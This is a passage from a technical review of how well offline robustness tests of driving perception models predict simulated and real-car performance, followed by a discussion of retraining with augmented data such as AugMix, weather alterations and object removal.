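Researchers have compared offline scores with simulated driving since at least 2018, with very different results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the two for 45 steering networks. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested each of 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system. The table gives the strength of the correlation between offline score and driving performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

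| Study | Offline measure | Driving measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Average steering error | Distance from lane centre | Below 0.5 |
| Schreier and colleagues | AP | Driving score | 0.81 |
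| Schreier and colleagues | AP | Number of collisions | 0.90 |
| Aich and colleagues | Share of large relative steering errors | Driving score | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | Error weighted by the model's uncertainty | Driving score | 0.69 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

Codevilla and colleagues improved the correlation by adding images from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the sides. These images show roughly what the car would see after drifting off course, so they test whether the network would steer back. With the front camera alone, two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The correlation of 0.39 may understate the relation, because the researchers left out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and a narrower range of models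 usually lowers a correlation.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks in 90 scenarios each and found that the offline and simulator verdicts differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios. Of the 194 offline passes, 150 failed in the simulator, but only 2 of the 76 offline failures passed there. Because 83% of all the simulated drives failed, an offline failure only raised the probability of failing in the simulator from 83% to 97%. These totals also depend on the limits the researchers chose, which were an average steering error of 2.5 degrees and a distance of about a metre from the lane centre. Schreier and colleagues mention a later replication with improved methods that found a closer relation between offline and simulator results.

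*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical testing, called testing a model on its own ineffective for autonomous vehicles in production. Schreier and colleagues' results are the best argument against such a general claim. Their offline scores took about four minutes to calculate, compared with three days of simulation for each detector. However, they calculated the scores from data logged during the same simulated drives, so each detector was scored on situations its own driving had led to. A recording made by another driver wouldn't contain those situations. All the detectors also worked with the same planner.

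The evidence is mixed on whether scoring detections by their effect on the planner improves on standard detection scores. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed such a measure and found that people agreed with it more often than with standard scores. But when Schreier and colleagues measured how far detection errors moved the planned path, the correlation with collisions was 0.77, lower than for plain AP.

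Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. They also optimised the weights, so the measure's advantage could shrink on new models. On a small remote-controlled car driving longer routes, a plain average of steering and speed errors correlated better with the driving score.

Most of these studies test whether offline scores rank models correctly. A robustness tester also needs to know which alterations are dangerous for a particular model, and whether those findings hold for a real car.

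### Seventy-two alterations and a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) collected 41 camera and 31 lidar alterations and tested them with a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The street is 450 metres long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the right-hand lane. The car drove at 20 km/h.

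It had two separate driving systems. In the camera tests, a small neural network modelled on DAVE-2 turned each image into a steering command. In the lidar tests, a program called Autoware Mini removed the points on the ground, grouped the remaining ones into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and planned a path around the boxes. The researchers tested the alterations at three levels:

1. **Offline.** They altered a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and compared each system's output with its output for the original recording.
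2. **Hardware-in-the-loop.** They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers and measured how long each alteration took.
3. **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** They altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself, so every steering command changed what the sensors recorded next.

On the street, they began with the highest severity and tried lower severities only after a failure. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle, left the road, steered far too much or too little in a curve, or steered too erratically to start. They did 119 runs.

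### Alterations that take too long

The hardware-in-the-loop tests were needed because a tester can pause a recording or a simulator but not a moving car. With 30 images and five point clouds arriving every second, the software must alter each image within 33 milliseconds and each point cloud within 200 milliseconds. If it takes longer, the altered data arrive late, and the tester can't tell whether the delay or the alteration caused a failure.

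Two physical snow models, which calculate how snowflakes scatter laser light, took about 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. At 20 km/h, the car would have travelled about 120 and 200 metres in that time. Eleven of the 31 lidar alterations were too slow to use on the road, as were several camera alterations, including fog.

Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote faster versions of the lidar weather effects, which work much like the simple fog model described earlier. The fast snow took 1.6 milliseconds but was much milder than the slow versions. In the offline test, the lidar system still made 89% of its original detections in the fast snow, compared with 35% and 43% in the two slow versions. The fast fog was harsher, leaving 77% of detections, compared with 88% and 95% in the two slower versions. The street results for the fast versions therefore can't substitute for results from the physical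 models.

### How well the offline results predicted the street

Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked the combinations of alteration and severity twice, by their effect offline and by their effect on the street. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

| Offline measure | Measure on the street | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Overlap of the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
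| Camera: squared steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0% |
| Camera: largest steering deviation | Unsteady steering | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.67) | 20% |
| Lidar: lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61) | 40% |
| Lidar: error in object position | Distance from normal path | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.44) | 20% |

The correlations with failure rate are moderate, so the offline tests gave some useful information, but they were poor at picking out the worst cases. Of the five combinations that looked worst offline for each sensor, none was among the five worst on the street for the camera, and only two were for lidar.

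The overlap figures are less reliable than the correlations. The published results list one outcome for each combination, and more than 30 camera combinations failed. If these failures count as equally bad, the "five worst" depend on how the researchers broke the ties.

The mismatch is clearer for individual alterations. In the table, "steering error" is the average squared difference from the original steering command, and "kept" is the share of the original lidar detections that the system still found.

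| Alteration | Offline result | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: snowflakes | Error 2.66 | Passed only at the lowest severity |
| Camera: raindrops | Error 0.80 | Passed at the highest severity |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Error 0.35 | Failed at the three highest severities |
| Camera: glass blur | Error 0.23 | Failed at the three highest severities |
| Lidar: random point reduction | 74% kept | Passed at the highest severity |
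| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% kept | Failed at all three severities |
| Lidar: global point thinning | 97% kept | Failed at two of three severities |

Impulse noise removed few detections but caused two collisions and one failure to turn sharply enough. Random point reduction removed about a quarter of the detections, but the car still completed its route. Global thinning also deletes points, but its effect was mild offline and harmful on the street.

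Lambertenghi and colleagues think that flickering detections explain many of the lidar failures. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the output, which could keep the planner from settling on a path. In the successful runs, the system detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres, but an average doesn't show when the missed detections occurred. Impulse noise has no such figure because all its runs failed.

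False detections may also have contributed. The offline measure counts only the original detections that survive, so it would miss a phantom obstacle formed by a new cluster of displaced points. A car that swerves around a phantom obstacle can hit a real parked car. Counting new detections as well as lost ones would be an easy improvement to the offline test.

For the camera system, averaging hid brief but large errors. A white balance shift with an average error of only 0.01 changed the steering command at one moment by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. The system could also complete a run while driving poorly. With histogram equalisation, which redistributes the brightness levels in an image, it passed at the highest severity but steered less steadily than with any other camera alteration.

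### Offline results as a filter

A developer might use offline tests to choose which alterations to try on the street. Grouping the published results by alteration shows how well this would have worked here. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and an alteration counts as causing failure if it did so at any severity.

| Offline result | Alterations tested on the street | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: average error 0.3 or more | 15 | 11 |
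| Camera: average error below 0.3 | 21 | 4 |
| Lidar: less than 90% of detections kept | 10 | 9 |
| Lidar: at least 90% of detections kept | 10 | 7 |

The filter would have been fairly useful for the camera system, although it would have missed four harmful alterations. It would have been nearly useless for lidar, because seven of the ten alterations that looked mild offline still caused a failure.

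The lidar system may also have failed so often because it was close to failing on this street even with unaltered data. More than half of the camera alterations passed at the highest severity, so the camera system can't have failed often by chance. Chance is harder to rule out for the lidar system, because only 4 of its 20 alterations passed at that severity. To rule it out, the testers would need to drive the lidar system many times with the alteration software running but leaving the data unchanged. If the car failed in a third of these runs, for example, many of the failures in the table would have nothing to do with noise or missing points.

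### One car on one street

Failures clustered at particular places. Three of the five main clusters for the camera system were midway along the route, where the car turned too sharply, turned too little or drifted into parked cars after a bend. Most lidar failures were collisions near the start. On a straight, empty road, many of the same alterations would probably have been harmless, and the correlations would have been different. In Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations of camera failures, most collisions also happened in turns.

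The steering network had only eight main layers, and the researchers trained it on the same street in a different season. It turned images directly into steering commands, so a single bad image could turn the wheel immediately. A larger system that tracks objects over time might smooth out such errors. The lidar system found objects by clustering instead of using a neural network. If noise splits a parked car's points into two clusters, the system may report two small objects where a trained detector would recognise one car. The percentages therefore don't apply to the neural detectors in earlier sections.

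The study also can't show that offline tests predict failures better for cameras than for lidar. The two sensors fed different driving systems, on slightly different routes and on different days, and the intervals around 0.56 and 0.40 overlap.

Testing in a simulator doesn't remove the need to test on a real car either. Under JPEG compression, almost all the simulated failures described earlier were timeouts, whereas the real car, which drove at a fixed speed, failed by steering too sharply.

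A developer who can't test every alteration physically should include a random sample of those that passed offline. If 20 such alterations all pass on a test track, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the alterations that passed offline would cause a failure under the same conditions. Testing only the alterations with the worst offline scores doesn't provide this estimate, however many the developer tries.

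## Retraining on altered data

If simulated fog makes a detector miss pedestrians, developers can add foggy images to the training data and retrain the detector. Training on altered copies of existing data, known as data augmentation, is much cheaper than recording and labelling new drives in fog.

The same software can add fog to both training and test images. Before retraining, the foggy test images show how well the detector copes with an unfamiliar condition, but afterwards they show how well it has learned this particular fog. If the share of missed pedestrians falls from 30% to 10%, that could mean the detector has become more robust in general, or that it has learned something that works only on this software's images.

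### Noise that looks alike to people

A network can learn to handle one corruption without learning to handle a very similar one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on one type of noise and tested them on the same type or a different one. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range, but people see little difference between the two. A network trained and tested on uniform noise did better than people, while one trained on salt-and-pepper noise and tested on uniform noise did no better than guessing.

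Training on one corruption sometimes improves performance on another. In the corruption-grouping study described earlier, training on fog also helped with rain. Developers have to measure this effect for each pair, because visual similarity doesn't reliably predict it.

### Keeping some alterations for testing only

A fair test of retraining needs seeds and mutations that the detector has never trained on. The developer can proceed as follows:

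1. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set before altering anything. Keep all the frames from one street, with all their altered versions, in the same set.
2. Group similar mutations and reserve whole groups for testing. Shot noise is a weak test of the unfamiliar if the detector has trained on Gaussian noise.
3. Train a control version for the same length of time on unaltered copies of the same training images.
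4. Run the original, control and retrained versions on the test recordings, with no mutation, with the familiar mutations and with the reserved ones.

The control is necessary because extra training can improve a detector even without altered images. Suppose the original detector misses 30% of pedestrians under a mutation held out of retraining, the control misses 26% and the retrained version misses 18%. The altered images then account for 8 points of the 12-percentage-point improvement.

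A mutation held out of training stops being a fair test once the developer uses its results to decide what to train on next. The developer will also want to train the final product on every useful mutation, which leaves none in reserve. One solution is to train several trial versions, each leaving out a different group of mutations, and test each version on the group it left out. The results give an idea of how the final version would handle a corruption that nobody thought of.

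### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to stop networks from memorising particular corruptions by varying the training images at random. Their method treats each image as follows:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colours, and apply them one after another. This makes a chain.
2. Make three chains, each starting from the original image.
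3. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Average this mixture with the original image, again using a random weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make another altered version.
6. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three versions.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the chains change it to 130, 70 and 160. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 118. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 118, or about 111. Mixing keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort it badly.

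Step 6 uses the loss

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂).

Here L is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the original and the two altered versions. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If a network that distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists gives "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, JS is about 0.11. If all three probabilities are equal, JS is zero. The penalty trains the network to satisfy the metamorphic relation that the altered versions should get the same prediction as the original.

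Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training method | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the penalty | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, without the penalty | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Random variety alone brought almost two-thirds of the improvement. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

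### Different names, similar effects

Excluding the test corruptions from training by name may not be enough, because other training alterations may resemble them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure of how similar a training alteration is to a test corruption. Models performed better when the two were more similar. Recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and the paper concludes that these methods may not generalise well beyond the existing benchmark.

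AugMix's results are consistent with this. Its largest improvements on ImageNet-C were for contrast, where the corruption error fell by 21 points, and motion blur, where it fell by 18. For brightness, the error fell by only 7 points. Averaging several shifted copies of an image blurs its edges and lowers its contrast, so the network may have trained on images that resembled both corruptions.

### Retraining for simulated weather

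Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained both systems in their 2025 comparison of image alterations. They gave SegFormer, the segmentation model, one further training pass over altered images of a new street, then tested it on another street. They trained DAVE-2, the driving network, on data from two new roads in the Udacity simulator, then had it drive a separate set of test roads.

| Simulated condition | SegFormer: IoU before | SegFormer: IoU after | DAVE-2: failed drives before | DAVE-2: failed drives after |
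|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 12 | 6 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | – | – | 9 | 3 |
| Starry night | – | – | 11 | 3 |

The failure counts are safer to use than the published success rates. The paper describes 15 test roads, but most of its percentages match a total of 14. The 5% success rate it reports for the darkest condition also doesn't match the seven failures it lists for that condition.

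The rain results are better evidence of transfer than the fog and snow results, because the training alterations included simulated fog and snow but no rain. SegFormer's score rose by 0.265 in rain, far more than the 0.055 it gained in clear weather. The clear-weather gain may come only from training on another street, and the study had no control trained on unaltered data from that street.

DAVE-2 may have improved partly because it learned to recover from drifting. While the original network drove on altered images, a conventional controller calculated the correct steering and throttle commands in the background, and the network later learned from these. The new data therefore probably included moments when the car had drifted, together with the commands that would bring it back. Ordinary recordings of good driving contain few such moments.

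The retrained DAVE-2 steered less smoothly in every condition except fog, and in clear weather its jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. But jitter was measured only on successful drives, and the retrained network completed more roads, some of which may have been harder to drive smoothly.

### A cone detector for a racing car

Pettersen and Zhu compared four versions of a detector that a university racing team uses to find the cones beside a track. The baseline had not been trained on bad weather. The next version was trained on simulated images of seven weather and lighting conditions, and the average strength at which it first failed was 89.6%, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. Two later versions were trained further, one of them on real images of adverse conditions, but neither scored higher.

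Almost all of the gain came from two conditions. The score rose from 65% to 92.5% for sun flare and from 86.7% to 100% for brightening, which together add about 5.8 points to the average over seven conditions. In snow, even the best retrained version scored lower than the baseline, at 69.7% compared with 72.4%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the detector may have forgotten some of what it had learned, a common problem when networks train on new data. The evidence for this is weak, because there were 100 test images and the snow simulation was flawed, as described earlier.

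The experiment provides little evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the test used the same seven types of conditions as the training. The improved version was also trained on extra images of orange cones, which were rare in the original data, so the weather images may not account for all of the improvement.

### Mud, raindrops and glare on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera-based steering network of the Volkswagen Passat used in their 2026 street tests. They made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the alteration and severity at random, and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. The original and retrained networks then both drove the full route three times in each of five real conditions.

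| Condition | Original: completed runs | Retrained: completed runs | How the original failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Left the road; collided |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Steered too sharply twice; collided once |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Steered too sharply twice; collided once |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Collided three times |

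Across the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The researchers also alternated between the two versions, so a change in the light is less likely to have favoured one of them. In ordinary conditions, the retrained network strayed about 14% less from the normal path and steered more steadily, unlike the retrained network in the simulator.

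The retrained network's reliability is much less certain. Three successes in three runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Even if all 12 runs were independent and equally difficult, the upper limit would still be 22%. All the runs also used the same retrained network, and repeating the training could produce a better or worse one.

Both versions had trained on the test street, so the retrained network may have learned to recognise that street through a dirty windscreen, even though the season and the parked cars had changed. A fair test of general robustness would use a street that neither version had trained on.

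The difficult conditions were also partly familiar, because the training alterations included simulated raindrops, sun glare and dark splatters that resemble mud. The wet road had no close counterpart in the training alterations, so it is the experiment's best test of transfer, but the comparison there is only three completed runs against one.

### Training on images with objects removed

Augmentation can also reduce a network's dependence on context. Shetty and colleagues added images with one object removed to their segmentation model's training data, so that the data showed the same road with and without cars. Removing objects at random lowered the mean IoU on ordinary images from 0.377 to 0.320, because the removed objects were often too large for inpainting. The best version, which scored 0.385, mostly removed objects that the model already segmented well and penalised the model for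 still predicting them in the filled patch.

After this training, removing cars affected road segmentation in 9% of cases instead of 21%, and sidewalk segmentation in 14% instead of 22%. However, the same inpainting model had edited the training and test images, so the segmentation model may have partly learned to ignore inpainting artefacts. On unedited photographs without cars, which avoid this problem, the IoU rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for roads and from 0.40 to 0.46 for sidewalks. The retrained model still did much better when cars were present, with an IoU of 0.86 for roads and 0.65 for sidewalks.

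A better score on the removal test didn't always mean a better result on real images. Shetty and colleagues retrained their classifier either by adding images with random removals or by penalising it for scoring an image without an object above one that contained it. The penalty reduced such errors from 34% to 25% of cases, while random removals reduced them only to 32%. But on photographs of objects in unusual situations, average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.52 with the penalty and to 0.54 with random removals. The order reversed when the classifiers were trained on fewer images, so neither method is clearly better.

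### Losing accuracy on clean data

Augmentation can raise or lower a model's error on unaltered images. AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error on clean ImageNet images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Training on copies redrawn in various artistic styles also made the network more robust to corruption, but raised its clean error to 27.2%. Combining the two methods gave the lowest corruption error, with a clean error of 25.2%.

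Adversarial training, which uses images altered by a worst-case search, caused a much larger loss of accuracy on clean images. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised the average error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3% and lowered the error on corrupted images only from 29.0% to 27.2%.

Object removal also lowered performance in one test by Shetty and colleagues. A model trained to segment only cars, roads and sidewalks scored 0.774 overall without edited images and 0.742 with them. But a model trained with edited images on a smaller dataset scored 0.82, which suggests that such scores can vary considerably between training runs.

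Even a small loss on clean data can outweigh a large gain in bad weather. Suppose retraining cuts the share of missed pedestrians in fog from 30% to 20% but raises it in clear weather from 5% to 6%. If the car meets 2% of its pedestrians in fog, the overall miss rate rises from 5.5% to about 6.3%. The retrained detector would miss fewer pedestrians overall only if the car met more than about 9% of them in fog.
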